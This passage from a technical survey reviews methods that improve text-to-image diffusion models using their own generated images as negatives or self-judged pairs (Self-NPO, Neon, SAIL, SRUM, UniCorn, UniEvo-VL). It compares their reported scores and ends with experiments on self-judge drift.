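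Changing the training data made little difference. Shuffling the prompts so that they no longer matched the images lowered PickScore from 21.58 to 21.55, and mildly corrupting the negative images, for example by blurring them, raised it to 21.60. Mismatched prompts may add little because ordinary guidance already steers away from images that don't match the prompt.

### A negative model without labels

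Swapped pairs still require people to rank images. *Self-NPO* (2025) replaces these pairs with the generator's own images. The paper argues that these images contain invented objects, incoherent structures and blurry details, all of which people dislike. A copy of the generator trained on them should become somewhat worse while still resembling the original.

Generating complete images for training is slow, so the method uses only part of the denoising process. Each training step works as follows:

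1. Take a real image with its caption and add noise up to a random level.
2. Let a copy of the generator remove noise for up to five of the usual 25 steps. This gives a partly denoised image $x_t$.
3. From $x_t$, predict the clean image $\hat x_0$ in one jump.
4. Add fresh noise to $x_t$ to reach a higher noise level $s$.
5. Train the negative model to predict $\hat x_0$ from this noisier image, by reducing $\|\hat x_0 - f_\theta(x_s, s, c)\|^2$.
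6. Move the copy used in step 2 slightly towards the negative model, so that quality declines gradually.

Step 4 adds noise to $x_t$ rather than $\hat x_0$ because $\hat x_0$ is an average of many possible pictures and therefore too smooth. Adding noise to $\hat x_0$ would give the model inputs that never occur during generation. *Self-NPO* proves that adding noise to $x_t$ gives, on average, the same training target as using complete images from the generator.

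An ideal generator would learn nothing from training on its own images, since they already follow the distribution it has learned. The decline has to come from faults in how a real generator produces images. *Self-NPO* deliberately adds a fault by setting the guidance strength to $-5$ in step 2. In the example above, this gives $-4 \times 0.50 + 5 \times 0.40 = 0$, which is beyond the negative prediction of $0.40$, so the copy steers away from the prompt. Training on the resulting images improved the final images further.

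The published version has "data-free" in its title. The method needs no preference labels, but for Stable Diffusion, step 1 used 500,000 images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. These images may matter more than the title suggests. A version that ran all 25 denoising steps reached a PickScore of 20.78, barely above untuned SD1.5 at 20.76 and below the shortened version at 20.97, although its ImageReward also rose clearly.

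### Results and training cost of Self-NPO

The table shows scores on Pick-a-Pic prompts, all from *Self-NPO*. It omits HPSv2 because the paper gives two different HPSv2 scores for untuned SD1.5, 26.84 and 25.01.

| Generator | Negative model | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, untuned | None | 20.75 | 0.11 | 5.54 |
| | Swapped pairs | 21.26 | 0.20 | 5.67 |
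| | Self-NPO | 21.00 | 0.28 | 5.61 |
| SD1.5 with Diffusion-DPO | None | 21.12 | 0.27 | 5.65 |
| | Swapped pairs | 21.58 | 0.31 | 5.76 |
| | Self-NPO | 21.34 | 0.41 | 5.71 |
| SDXL, untuned | None | 22.06 | 0.62 | 6.11 |
| | Swapped pairs | 22.25 | 0.68 | 6.14 |
| | Self-NPO | 22.26 | 0.67 | 6.23 |
| SDXL with Diffusion-DPO | None | 22.57 | 0.86 | 6.10 |
| | Swapped pairs | 22.69 | 0.92 | 6.11 |
| | Self-NPO | 22.67 | 0.88 | 6.18 |

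On SD1.5, Self-NPO improved PickScore about half as much as swapped pairs did, but it improved ImageReward more. On SDXL, the two methods performed nearly equally. Self-NPO also raised every score of an SD1.5 model tuned with SePPO, which uses the generator's own images as the losing examples in training, so the two uses of self-generated images can complement each other.

Self-NPO does not replace preference tuning. Untuned SDXL with a Self-NPO negative model scored 22.26 on PickScore, below the 22.57 of SDXL tuned with Diffusion-DPO alone. Adding Self-NPO to the Diffusion-DPO model raised its score by only 0.10. On the scale that PickScore uses in training, a difference of that size corresponds to a predicted preference of about 52% for the higher-scoring image.

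In the published version, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) put Self-NPO's training compute at less than 1% of that of Negative Preference Optimisation. For SD1.5, training all the weights on swapped pairs takes about 384 GPU-hours, the same as Diffusion-DPO. Self-NPO took 2, or about 0.5% of that. But developers can also run swapped training with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. This took 153.6 GPU-hours, which raises Self-NPO's share to 1.3%. The saving is large in both cases, even without counting the cost of collecting the labels.

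Developing the negative model still requires judging images, because the model becomes too different from the generator if it is trained for too long. *Self-NPO* therefore monitors image quality on a separate set of prompts and stops training when quality no longer improves. For SDXL, this took only 200 steps.

### Why a model gets worse on its own images

Self-NPO relies on model collapse, a well-known problem in which generators that train on their own images lose quality, variety or both. One cause is that samplers favour images to which the model already assigns a high probability. Suppose a generator has learned that 20% of dogs in photographs are running and 80% are standing, and its sampler squares these probabilities before rescaling them. Only 6% of the generated dogs will be running. If a second model learns that 6% from the images and uses the same sampler, only 0.4% of its dogs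 will be running. The second model also copies any visual faults in the images.

*Collapse or Thrive* confirms, in experiments on simple statistical models and language models, that developers can contain model collapse by choosing how they use real and generated data.

Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, use the decline as a signal. They briefly train a generator with weights $\theta_r$ on its own images, which gives worse weights $\theta_s$. Then they move the original weights in the opposite direction:

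$$\theta_{\text{Neon}} = \theta_r + w\,(\theta_r - \theta_s)$$

Expanding this expression gives the same form as the guidance formula, but it combines weights once instead of predictions at every step. If self-training moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.48, then $w = 1$ sets it to 0.52. In the dog example, self-training makes running dogs rarer, so the reversed step should make them more common again.

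The reversal helps if self-training and training on unlimited real data would push the weights in broadly opposite directions. Alemohammad and colleagues prove that this happens when the sampler favours likely images and the model is already good. They approximate the change in the model's error on real data as a helpful term proportional to $w$ plus a harmful term proportional to $w^2$. For example, if the change is $-0.2w + 0.1w^2$, it is $-0.1$ at $w = 1$, zero at $w = 2$ and $+0.3$ at $w = 3$. If the sampler favours unlikely images, the reversed step would make a good model worse.

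On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Neon improved a diffusion model's Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 1.78 to 1.38 with 6,000 generated images. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. As $w$ increased, the images covered more of the variety in the real data, up to a point, but looked less realistic individually. Neon thus corrects a lack of variety, which is not the fault that preference tuning targets.

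Two control experiments address whether the negatives should come from the model itself. Using a diffusion model's own images as negatives lowered its FID from 1.97 to 1.38, while images from two other kinds of generator lowered it to 1.59 and 1.80. Artificially corrupted photographs brought no improvement. For this method, the useful signal therefore comes from mistakes that generators actually make, especially the model's own.

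### Exaggerating the model's faults

In *Improving Generative Model Self-Training with Geometrically Modified Outputs* (September 2026), Batsell, Walker and Baraniuk tried to strengthen this signal by altering the generated images before training on them. They worked with one-step generators, which turn a list of random numbers $z$ into an image in a single pass.

They started by measuring how a generator responds to small changes in $z$. The Jacobian matrix $J_z$ records these responses and can be broken down into independent directions of change in the image, each with a strength called a singular value. The effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, summarises how many directions matter. Four equal values give an effective rank of 4, while values that make up 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% of the total give about 1.2.

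Batsell and colleagues trained a generator called MeanFlow on 30,000 of its own images for 50 epochs and tracked its effective rank at 16 fixed values of $z$. The effective rank collapsed, meaning fewer and fewer directions dominated the output. They plot the decline but do not give its size. In an earlier workshop paper, *A Geometric Perspective on Recursive Synthetic Training*, they also found that the directions become poor in quality.

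Geometrically modified outputs imitate this collapse in advance. The method writes an image as $J_z z + b_z$, where $b_z$ is a fixed remainder, and changes the singular values $\sigma_k$ so that the strongest direction gains what the others lose:

$$\tilde\sigma_1^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \alpha \sum_{k \ge 2} \sigma_k^2, \qquad \tilde\sigma_k^2 = (1-\alpha)\,\sigma_k^2 \quad (k \ge 2)$$

The setting $\alpha$ is unrelated to the mixing factor in Negative Preference Optimisation. If the squared values are 9, 4 and 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, they become 10, 3.2 and 0.8, with the same total. The altered images exaggerate distortions that were already present. A copy of the generator trains on them, and Neon moves the original weights the other way. The table gives the FID of five generators trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes:

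| Generator | Original | Neon, ordinary outputs | Neon, modified outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMM | 8.34 | 7.32 | 6.25 |
| MeanFlow B/2 | 6.08 | 5.70 | 5.60 |
| MeanFlow L/2 | 3.97 | 3.74 | 3.70 |
| AlphaFlow B/2 | 5.55 | 5.36 | 5.16 |
| AlphaFlow XL/2 | 2.93 | 2.64 | 2.59 |

With the best setting of $\alpha$ for each generator, the modification roughly doubled Neon's improvement on IMM and AlphaFlow B/2 and increased it by 17% to 26% on the other three. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1, the modified outputs still did better than ordinary ones on four of the five generators and matched them on the fifth. On MeanFlow B/2, adding random noise of the same size to the images worked less well, so the direction of the change matters. On IMM, Batsell and colleagues also steered away from the worse model at every generation step instead of merging weights, which lowered the FID to 7.59 with ordinary outputs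 and 6.92 with modified ones.

The whole procedure took at most about 1.1% of the computing originally used to train each generator. But none of these generators takes a written prompt, and FID does not measure which pictures people prefer. It is an open question whether exaggerated faults would also improve a negative model for Stable Diffusion.

### Two sets of weights and more settings to tune

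Negative Preference Optimisation and Self-NPO don't use losing images to update the final generator's weights, so any damage is confined to the negative model. If the results are disappointing, the user can restore the original generator by switching off the negative model. Neon lacks this protection because its reversed step changes the generator itself.

A poor negative model can still make images worse when it is used for guidance. Guidance suppresses whatever the negative model generates more often than the positive one, even if it isn't a flaw. If the negative model happens to generate more blue skies, the final images will have fewer of them.

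Generating images this way mainly requires more memory, since the computer has to store and load two sets of weights. LoRA reduces the extra memory considerably. A generator that already uses guidance makes the same number of predictions per step as before, but one that works without guidance would need twice as many. Neon avoids both the extra memory and the extra predictions by merging the weights beforehand.

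The results also depend on several settings, including $\alpha$. For DreamShaper, a fine-tuned version of SD1.5, reducing $\alpha$ from 1.0 to 0.8 in Self-NPO raised the aesthetic score from 6.20 to 6.56 but lowered ImageReward from 0.80 to 0.65, below the 0.68 DreamShaper had without a negative model. The drop in ImageReward probably means that the pictures followed the prompt less closely.

The gains also depend on guidance strength. On SDXL, Self-NPO raised PickScore by 0.16 to 0.21 at every guidance setting from 5 to 9. It raised ImageReward by 0.08 at a setting of 6 and by 0.01 at 8, but lowered it by 0.02 at 9. For Neon's merged version of one ImageNet generator, Alemohammad and colleagues reached an FID of 2.01 by tuning $w$ and the guidance scale together, but only 3.01 by tuning them separately.

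## Letting the model choose its own winners and losers

Self-play treats every generated image as a loser, and methods that deliberately damage photographs always use the damaged version as the loser. A developer can instead generate several images for one prompt and use the generator's own scores to pick the best as the winner and the worst as the loser. The winners then don't have to come from a dataset, and good generated images are no longer automatically treated as losers. The results depend on how well the generator can rank its own images.

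There are two kinds of self-judge. One uses noise errors to check which images the generator has become better at denoising since it was tuned on human preferences. This works with any diffusion model, but the scores can only reflect what the generator learned from the human preference pairs. The other kind requires a unified model, a single network that both generates images and answers questions about them. The developer asks it how well a picture fits the prompt. This judge needs no preference pairs and can identify a specific mistake, such as a missing cup.

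### Ranking images by noise error

He and colleagues use noise errors in SAIL, short for Self-Amplified Iterative Learning. The method starts with 50,000 human-labelled pairs drawn at random from Pick-a-Pic, about 6% of the pairs that Diffusion-DPO normally uses. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO on this seed set produces the first tuned model. After that, each round has four steps:

1. The current model generates eight images for each of 10,000 to 20,000 new prompts.
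2. The self-judge scores the images. The highest-scoring image for each prompt becomes the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser.
3. The developer mixes these pairs with human pairs from the seed set.
4. The current model trains on the mixture with Diffusion-DPO, using a frozen copy of itself as the reference model.

The score is the implicit reward, averaged over ten random draws of time step and noise:

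$$\bar r(x) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\Big(\|\epsilon_j-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_{t_j})\|^2-\|\epsilon_j-\epsilon_\theta(x_{t_j})\|^2\Big)$$

Averaging ten draws reduces the random error of the score to about a third. The probability that image A is better than image B is then $\sigma(\bar r(A) - \bar r(B))$. The reference used for scoring stays fixed across rounds, unlike the one used in training. The paper uses the same symbol for the untuned model and the seed-tuned one, but only the untuned model makes sense as the reference in the first round, because comparing the seed-tuned model with itself would make every score zero.

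In this example, $\beta$ is 5,000 as in the main experiments, and there are four images instead of eight:

| Image | Reference model's error | Current model's error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0520 | 0.0514 | 1.50 |
| B | 0.0480 | 0.0478 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.0610 | 0.0611 | −0.25 |
| D | 0.0450 | 0.0454 | −1.00 |

A becomes the winner and D the loser, with a 92% probability that A is better. D has the lowest error of the four images under both models, so it is the kind of image the generator produces most readily. But it ranks last because preference tuning has made the model worse at denoising it.

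Scoring images takes much less compute than generating them. Scoring one takes 20 noise predictions, ten from each model, while generating one with SD1.5 takes about 100, assuming 50 steps with guidance. Over three rounds, SD1.5 generates 400,000 images for 50,000 pairs.

### Why the preferences grow stronger

The scores extend the preferences learned from the seed pairs to new prompts and images, but they add no new information about what people like. Training on the resulting pairs pushes the model further in the direction it has already moved.

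An idealised version shows how fast this could go. Suppose the winner is drawn at random with the probability from the scoring formula, $\beta$ is the same for scoring and training, and each round trains to its optimum on unlimited generated pairs. Then

$$p_{i+1}(x|c) \propto p_i(x|c)\,\frac{p_i(x|c)}{p_0(x|c)}$$

where $p_0$ is the untuned model and $p_i$ the model at the start of the round. The change from the untuned model, measured in logarithms, doubles every round. If seed training has halved the odds of badly drawn hands, the odds fall to a quarter of their original value after one round, a sixteenth after two and 1/256 after three.

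Accidental preferences grow at the same rate. If the seed training happened to double the odds of oversaturated colours, three rounds would multiply them by 256. SAIL always makes the higher-scoring image the winner, which amplifies preferences even more than a random draw. Real training stops far short of the optimum, so actual changes are much smaller, but only the human pairs in the mixture can correct a mistaken preference.

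The ratio of human to generated pairs isn't entirely clear. He and colleagues give it as 0.25, which means one human pair for every four generated ones. In their algorithm, however, the mixing coefficient is the share of generated pairs. If 0.25 refers to that coefficient, three-quarters of the training pairs are human ones.

### Results with 6% of the human pairs

The table gives average scores on the 500 Pick-a-Pic test prompts. "Seed pairs only" is the model before the first round of self-judging.

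| Model | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, Diffusion-DPO on all pairs | 21.07 | 26.57 | 0.2056 | 5.48 |
| SD1.5, seed pairs only | 20.80 | 26.38 | 0.0715 | 5.42 |
| SAIL, round 1 | 20.89 | 26.49 | 0.1137 | 5.46 |
| SAIL, round 2 | 20.95 | 26.65 | 0.1729 | 5.47 |
| SAIL, round 3 | 21.00 | 26.75 | 0.2329 | 5.49 |
| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO on all pairs | 22.59 | 27.27 | 0.9336 | 6.02 |
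| SDXL, seed pairs only | 22.40 | 27.08 | 0.8705 | 6.04 |
| SAIL, round 1 | 22.53 | 27.21 | 0.9355 | 6.08 |
| SAIL, round 2 | 22.51 | 27.32 | 0.9844 | 6.16 |

The abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026 overstates the results when it says that SAIL "consistently outperforms" the best existing methods. On both generators, SAIL beats Diffusion-DPO on three scorers but loses on PickScore. On the HPSv2 prompts, SAIL is ahead for all four styles with SD1.5, but with SDXL it is slightly behind for paintings (27.78 against 27.82). Another baseline, Diffusion-SPO, uses a separate scorer trained on Pick-a-Pic to compare partly denoised images. On SD1.5, Diffusion-SPO beats SAIL on PickScore (21.20) and the aesthetic score (5.68), ties on HPSv2 and loses on ImageReward.

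PickScore is also the scorer closest to Diffusion-DPO's training data. SAIL thus roughly matches Diffusion-DPO with far fewer human labels, which is a useful result.

Some of the improvement comes from the seed pairs. Training on them alone produced 59% of the PickScore gain that Diffusion-DPO achieved with all the pairs on SDXL, and 40% on SD1.5. Most of the human labels in Pick-a-Pic therefore add relatively little, even without self-judging. The later rounds also train the model for longer and reuse the seed pairs. The tables include no model trained on the seed pairs alone for the same number of steps, so they don't separate the benefit of the self-labelled pairs from that of extra training.

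The clearest gains came when He and colleagues started from a model already tuned on all the human pairs. Two rounds on prompts from another collection, JourneyDB, raised SD1.5's scores from 21.07 to 21.27 on PickScore, from 26.57 to 26.81 on HPSv2 and from 0.21 to 0.43 on ImageReward. This version beat Diffusion-DPO on every scorer, though it no longer saved any labelling. Longer training may again explain some of the gain, since it also helped Diffusion-DPO, up to a point, in the Negative Preference Optimisation experiments.

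The improvement also levels off. On PartiPrompts, a fourth round with SD1.5 raised HPSv2 from 27.19 to 27.26 and the aesthetic score from 5.34 to 5.36, but PickScore fell from 21.62 to 21.61 and ImageReward from 0.320 to 0.307.

### Other ways to pick the pairs

To test the self-judge, He and colleagues replaced it with the aesthetic scorer for one round. They also tried picking two of the eight images at random instead of the best and the worst.

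| SD1.5 after one round | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed pairs only, the starting point | 26.38 | 0.0715 | 5.42 |
| Self-judge, best against worst | 26.49 | 0.1137 | 5.46 |
| Self-judge, random pair | 26.40 | 0.1055 | 5.44 |
| Aesthetic scorer as judge | 26.35 | 0.0936 | 5.53 |

The aesthetic scorer produced the largest gain in aesthetic score and a small loss on HPSv2. It is a weak baseline because it does not take the prompt into account. A comparison with PickScore or ImageReward as the judge would better test whether self-judging can replace an external scorer.

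Random pairs achieved about 80% of the ImageReward gain but less than a fifth of the HPSv2 gain. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring images should help most when the judge is unreliable. If the scores and the true quality of the images are normally distributed with a correlation of only 0.3, the higher-scoring image in a random pair is the better one about 60% of the time. For the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight images, this rises to about 73%, because the gap between their scores is two and a half times as wide on average.

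### Training without human pairs

He and colleagues also ran the second round on generated pairs alone:

| SD1.5 | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 20.89 | 26.49 | 0.1137 |
| Round 2, with human pairs | 20.95 | 26.65 | 0.1729 |
| Round 2, without human pairs | 20.86 | 26.55 | 0.1564 |

They call the result without human pairs a significant drop. All three scores are lower than the mixed version's, but only PickScore fell from the previous round.

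More serious problems did not show up in the scores. Images generated from different random starting noise began to look alike, and the self-judge's scores became inflated, exceeding 90%. The judge's accuracy also fell from the first round, so more of the new pairs were mislabeled. This growing gap between a self-judge's scores and independent measures of quality is called judge drift. It is particularly hard to notice from inside the training loop because the self-judge's rising scores look like progress.

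### Asking a unified model about its own images

Unified models often detect mistakes that they can't avoid when generating. Such a model may draw three cups when prompted for two, then correctly label the picture as a mismatch. Checking an image is easier than making one, and several methods use this difference to improve the generator.

In *SRUM* (2025), Jin, Niu and colleagues had a unified model score separate regions of its own images. They mainly used BAGEL, which has one group of weights specialised for understanding images and another for generating them, with shared attention. They took the prompts from the training set of T2I-CompBench, a benchmark for objects, attributes, counts and spatial relations.

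BAGEL writes out its reasoning about the prompt, then generates an image. A separate segmentation model proposes regions of the image, and BAGEL checks which ones correspond to things in the prompt. It gives each matching region a score $R$ between −1 and 1, with a written reason, and gives the overall composition a score $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The part of the model that judges stays frozen, and all the scores are stored before training starts.

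BAGEL's image generator predicts a velocity $v_\theta$, the difference between noise and image, instead of the noise itself. The SRUM loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha R \odot (v_\theta - v)^2\big] + \lambda_c\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|v_\theta - v\|^2\big]$$

where $v$ is the correct velocity for the generated image and $\odot$ multiplies each region by its own score. The second term keeps the model close to the images it already makes. With the best setting, $\lambda_c = 0.5$, and both terms averaged in the same way, each region has a total weight of $\alpha R + 0.5$:

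| Region score $R$ | Composition $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| −0.9 | −0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

A positive weight trains the model towards a region, and a negative weight pushes it away. SRUM therefore mostly trains the model to imitate its own images, giving good regions more influence than poor ones. It pushes the model away only from badly flawed regions in well-composed images. If the composition is as poor as possible, every region gets a weight of 0.5, so the loss doesn't penalise even severe faults.

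On T2I-CompBench, SRUM raised BAGEL's overall score from 82.18 to 86.55 without written reasoning and from 84.46 to 88.37 with it. The abstract overstates the gain by reporting a rise from 82.18 to 88.37, which compares the untrained model without reasoning to the trained model with it. Without reasoning, counting improved most, from 70.40 to 78.52. A second unified model, BLIP3o, gained only 1.09 points overall. A Qwen model that interprets images graded these tests. Older automatic measures showed smaller improvements.

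Jin and colleagues also trained BAGEL with plain SFT, using the same generated images without weighting them by score. On T2I-ReasonBench, which tests prompts that require reasoning, SFT raised the score from 43.82 to 45.37, and SRUM raised it to 46.75. About half of SRUM's gain therefore came from training on the model's own images rather than from the judge's scores. On GenEval, SFT lowered the score for object positions from 0.64 to 0.59, while SRUM left it unchanged.

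### One model as proposer, solver and judge

*UniCorn* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has the unified model, BAGEL, write the prompts as well. As the proposer, BAGEL writes 5,000 prompts in ten categories. As the solver, it generates eight images for each prompt with different random seeds and settings. As the judge, it assesses each image in writing against criteria for that category, then scores it from 0 to 10. The method discards any prompt whose best image scores below 7.

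The results become four kinds of training example:

- 5,000 generation examples, in which the model learns to produce the best image from the prompt.
- 5,000 caption examples, in which it learns to recover the prompt from the best image.
- 3,000 judgement examples, in which it learns to reproduce the judge's assessment of an image.
- 1,000 reflection examples, in which it receives the prompt, a low-scoring image and the assessment, and learns to produce the best image.

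UniCorn uses low-scoring images as input in the reflection examples and never pushes the model away from them, so a false negative does less harm than in Diffusion-DPO. If the "losing" image is as good as the winner, the model only learns to turn one good image into another.

UniCorn raised BAGEL's GenEval score from 78 to 82 and its DPG-Bench score from 84.0 to 86.8. On short prompts from TIIF, a test of how well images follow instructions, the score rose from 71.0 to 74.7. Leaving out the reflection examples reduced it to 73.8, so the low-scoring images helped slightly.

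The text examples mattered mainly because they preserved the model's ability to interpret images. When Han and colleagues trained BAGEL on the generation examples alone, its score on MME-P, a test of visual perception, fell from 1,685 to 311. With all four kinds of example, it stayed at 1,660. A unified model that lost this ability would also be useless as a judge in the next round, although UniCorn has only one round.

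### Turning criticism into a better prompt

*UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge's written criticism instead of a score. The generator is Qwen-Image-2512, and the judge is a model from the Qwen-VL family that stays fixed while the generator is trained. The judge is a self-judge only in the loose sense that Qwen-Image also uses a Qwen-VL model to process its prompts.

Suppose the prompt asks for two red cups and the generator draws three. The judge describes the mistake and writes a revised prompt that stresses exactly two cups. Training then uses two copies of the generator. The student receives the original prompt $p$, and the teacher, a slowly updated copy, receives the revised prompt $\tilde p$. The loss compares their predictions at each partly denoised image $s_j$ on the student's own path:

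$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(s_j, p) - v_{\bar\theta}(s_j, \tilde p)\big\|^2$$

Only the student's weights $\theta$ receive gradients. The student learns to respond to the original prompt as the teacher responds to the clearer one. The flawed image provides the criticism and the path, but the student isn't trained to reproduce or avoid it. If the judge finds nothing wrong with an image, the method skips it.

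An optional verification step generates a new image from the revised prompt with the same starting noise. The pair of prompts enters training only if the judge accepts this image as a match for the original prompt.

The table shows results for images generated directly from the original prompt. GenEval2 is a harder successor to GenEval. The last column measures how accurately the model renders text. GPT-5.6-Luna is an external model from OpenAI.

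| Training | GenEval | GenEval2 | Text rendering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.747 | 32.58 | 0.771 |
| Qwen-VL as judge | 0.808 | 32.37 | 0.761 |
| Qwen-VL as judge, with verification | 0.818 | 35.07 | 0.790 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna as judge | 0.882 | 35.53 | 0.775 |

Without verification, the Qwen-VL judge clearly improved only the GenEval score, and the other two fell slightly. With verification, all three improved. The gains came from prompts the untuned model handled badly. On prompts it already handled well, scores fell by 1 to 4 points out of 100, perhaps because the method never trains on images the judge accepts.

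Much of the benefit is also available without training. The untuned generator scored 0.826 on GenEval when it received one round of criticism and a revised prompt, slightly more than the trained model scored without that help. With the same help, the trained model scored 0.848. Training mainly saves the user the time and computation needed to criticise and redraw each image.

Wu and colleagues repeated the GenEval2 experiment with the newer Qwen-Image-2.1 and three random seeds. The average score rose from 13.30 to 40.37. They describe this generator as stronger than the older one, but its starting score was far below the older one's 32.58. Part of the gain may therefore come from recovering performance lost to settings that suited the new model badly.

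### What happens to the poor images

| Method | Source of the judgement | Use of poor images |
|---|---|---|
| SAIL | Noise errors compared with a reference model | Losers in Diffusion-DPO |
| SRUM | Frozen part of the unified model scores regions | Lower weight, and a push away from severe faults |
| UniCorn | The unified model scores whole images | Input for examples that correct them |
| UniEvo-VL | Fixed related model writes criticism | Starting point for a revised prompt |

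Of these four methods, only SAIL consistently uses the poor images as negatives. The gains of UniCorn and UniEvo-VL show that a generator can benefit from judgements of its own images, but not that training against the losers helps. Unified models can also supply preference pairs. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work by Yujin Han and others (2025), who built such pairs by scoring images with a unified model's understanding branch.

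### Whether a stronger outside judge helps

The two 2026 papers on unified models reach opposite conclusions about external judges. Han and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model, build the training data for BAGEL and concluded that the benefit was too small to justify using it. Wu and colleagues concluded that a stronger judge increases how much a model can improve itself.

The results differ less than these conclusions do. In UniCorn, using the outside model raised the TIIF score from 73.8 to 74.4 and the score on OneIG, a broad test of image generation, from 42.6 to 44.9. The score on WISE, which tests world knowledge, fell from 55 to 54. The main argument against the outside model is the result on UniCycle, a benchmark that Han and colleagues built themselves. In this test, BAGEL generates an image and then answers questions about it, and a prompt counts only if every answer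 is right. BAGEL scored 46.5 when trained on its own data and 40.0 when trained on data from the outside model.

UniCycle tests understanding as well as generation, and UniCorn trains on the judge's written assessments. When the judge is an outside model, BAGEL has to imitate that model's wording and reasoning. Han and colleagues suspect that the larger model's varied output is hard for BAGEL to learn. They also replaced the proposer and the judge together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of better judgement. UniEvo-VL avoids the imitation problem because its generator never learns to write criticism.

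The main evidence for GPT-5.6-Luna comes from GenEval, where it scored 0.882 against 0.808 for Qwen-VL without verification. Most of the difference came from placing objects correctly. On GenEval2, Luna led the verified Qwen-VL judge by only 0.46 points, less than the variation of about a point between runs of the untuned model. Checking the revised prompts therefore helped nearly as much on GenEval2 as switching to a stronger judge.

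The remaining difference probably comes from the judge's role. In UniCorn, the judge picks from eight images BAGEL has already made. If BAGEL gets a prompt right 60% of the time, nearly every set of eight contains a good image, and even a mediocre judge can often find it. At a 5% success rate, two-thirds of the sets contain no correct image for even a perfect judge to pick. A better judge therefore helps mainly between these extremes. In UniEvo-VL, the judge writes a new prompt, which can lead the teacher to predictions that the original prompt would rarely produce, so more precise criticism gives the student more to learn from.

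The SRUM experiments fit this explanation, since there too the judge only scores finished images. When Jin and colleagues replaced BAGEL's own scores with those of external Qwen models, the T2I-CompBench result fell slightly, from 88.37 to 87.52 with a 7-billion-parameter judge and 88.01 with a 32-billion-parameter one. They offer a different reason, which is that BAGEL's scores correlated more strongly with the final evaluator's (0.58) than the external judge's did (0.43). A larger model is therefore not necessarily a better judge of a particular generator's images.

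Both explanations could be true. To separate them, researchers would have to test the same weak judge and the same strong judge on both choosing among finished images and writing criticism. None of the three papers does this.

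## How a model's judgement of its own images drifts

When He and colleagues trained SAIL without human pairs, the self-judge's scores became inflated while its accuracy fell. The scores alone do not show whether the generator learned to make images that the judge overrates or the judge itself changed, which is possible because in SAIL the same network generates the images and helps to score them. Freezing the judge would prevent it from changing, but the generator could still learn to make images that it overrates.

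Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They use "self-verifier capture" to mean judge drift in which the self-judge's scores rise while independent measures of quality fall. They trained unified models on scores rather than preference pairs, so their results apply to preference pairs only by inference.

### Two judges, each frozen or shared

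The main experiments use Scale-RAE, a unified model with about 3.9 billion parameters. It combines a language model with a diffusion network, and both work on the same compressed version of an image, called a latent. The language model can therefore judge an image before a decoder turns the latent into a visible picture, which saves a lot of time.

Chen and Pan tested two kinds of self-judge:

- The question-answering judge gives the language model the latent and the prompt and asks whether they match. The score is the logit of the answer "Yes", a number that rises with the probability of that answer.
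- The denoising judge adds noise to the finished latent and measures how well the diffusion network can remove it again. A low error gives a high score.

Each judge had a frozen and a shared version. Training added LoRA adapters to both the language model and the diffusion network and left the original weights unchanged. The frozen version uses only the original weights, while the shared version also uses the adapters and so changes whenever the generator does. All four combinations trained the same adapters, so any difference between a judge's frozen and shared versions comes from the changes in the judge.

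Chen and Pan trained each combination five times with different random seeds. For a given seed, all the combinations received the same 2,000 prompts in the same order. The prompts were photo captions, and the researchers had first removed 191 captions that closely resembled benchmark prompts.

To track quality during training, they put HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward on a common scale and averaged them. They call this average the external panel, and it starts at zero for the untuned model. They also ran GenEval and DPG-Bench on the final models. None of these measures influenced the training in this part of the study.

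### How GRPO trains on scores

The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method first used for language models. At each step, the generator makes 12 images for one prompt, each from different random noise. The judge scores each image, and GRPO weights it by comparing its score with the group's average, as Group Preference Optimization does. Training makes above-average images more likely and below-average ones less likely. The below-average images are therefore self-generated negatives from the current model, although GRPO does not pair them with particular winners.

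As the exact probability of an image is expensive to compute, Chen and Pan use a substitute. They measure how badly the current model's predictions fit the denoising path that led to each image. If $E_i$ is this error for image $i$, the image's share of the group is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(-E_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-E_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the errors affect the shares. Training raises the shares of images with positive weights and lowers those of images with negative weights. A limit called clipping removes the incentive to change a share by more than 20% in one update.

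Adding the same amount to every score in a group leaves the weights unchanged, so a judge that starts to score all images higher does no harm unless it also ranks them wrongly.

The scores also enter the loss as fixed numbers, so training never adjusts the judge to get higher scores. If the judge shares weights with the generator, it changes only as a side effect of the updates that improve the generator's scores.

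### Exploiting a frozen judge

The table shows how the four combinations changed the model. Diversity measures how much the images for one prompt differ, scaled so that the untuned model scores 1. The paper gives DPG-Bench results only for the question-answering judge.

| Judge | GenEval, points out of 100 | DPG-Bench | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering, frozen | −7.6 | −3.0 | 0.91 |
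| Question-answering, shared | −9.4 | −3.9 | 0.85 |
| Denoising, frozen | −0.3 | – | 0.60 |
| Denoising, shared | −0.2 | – | 0.56 |

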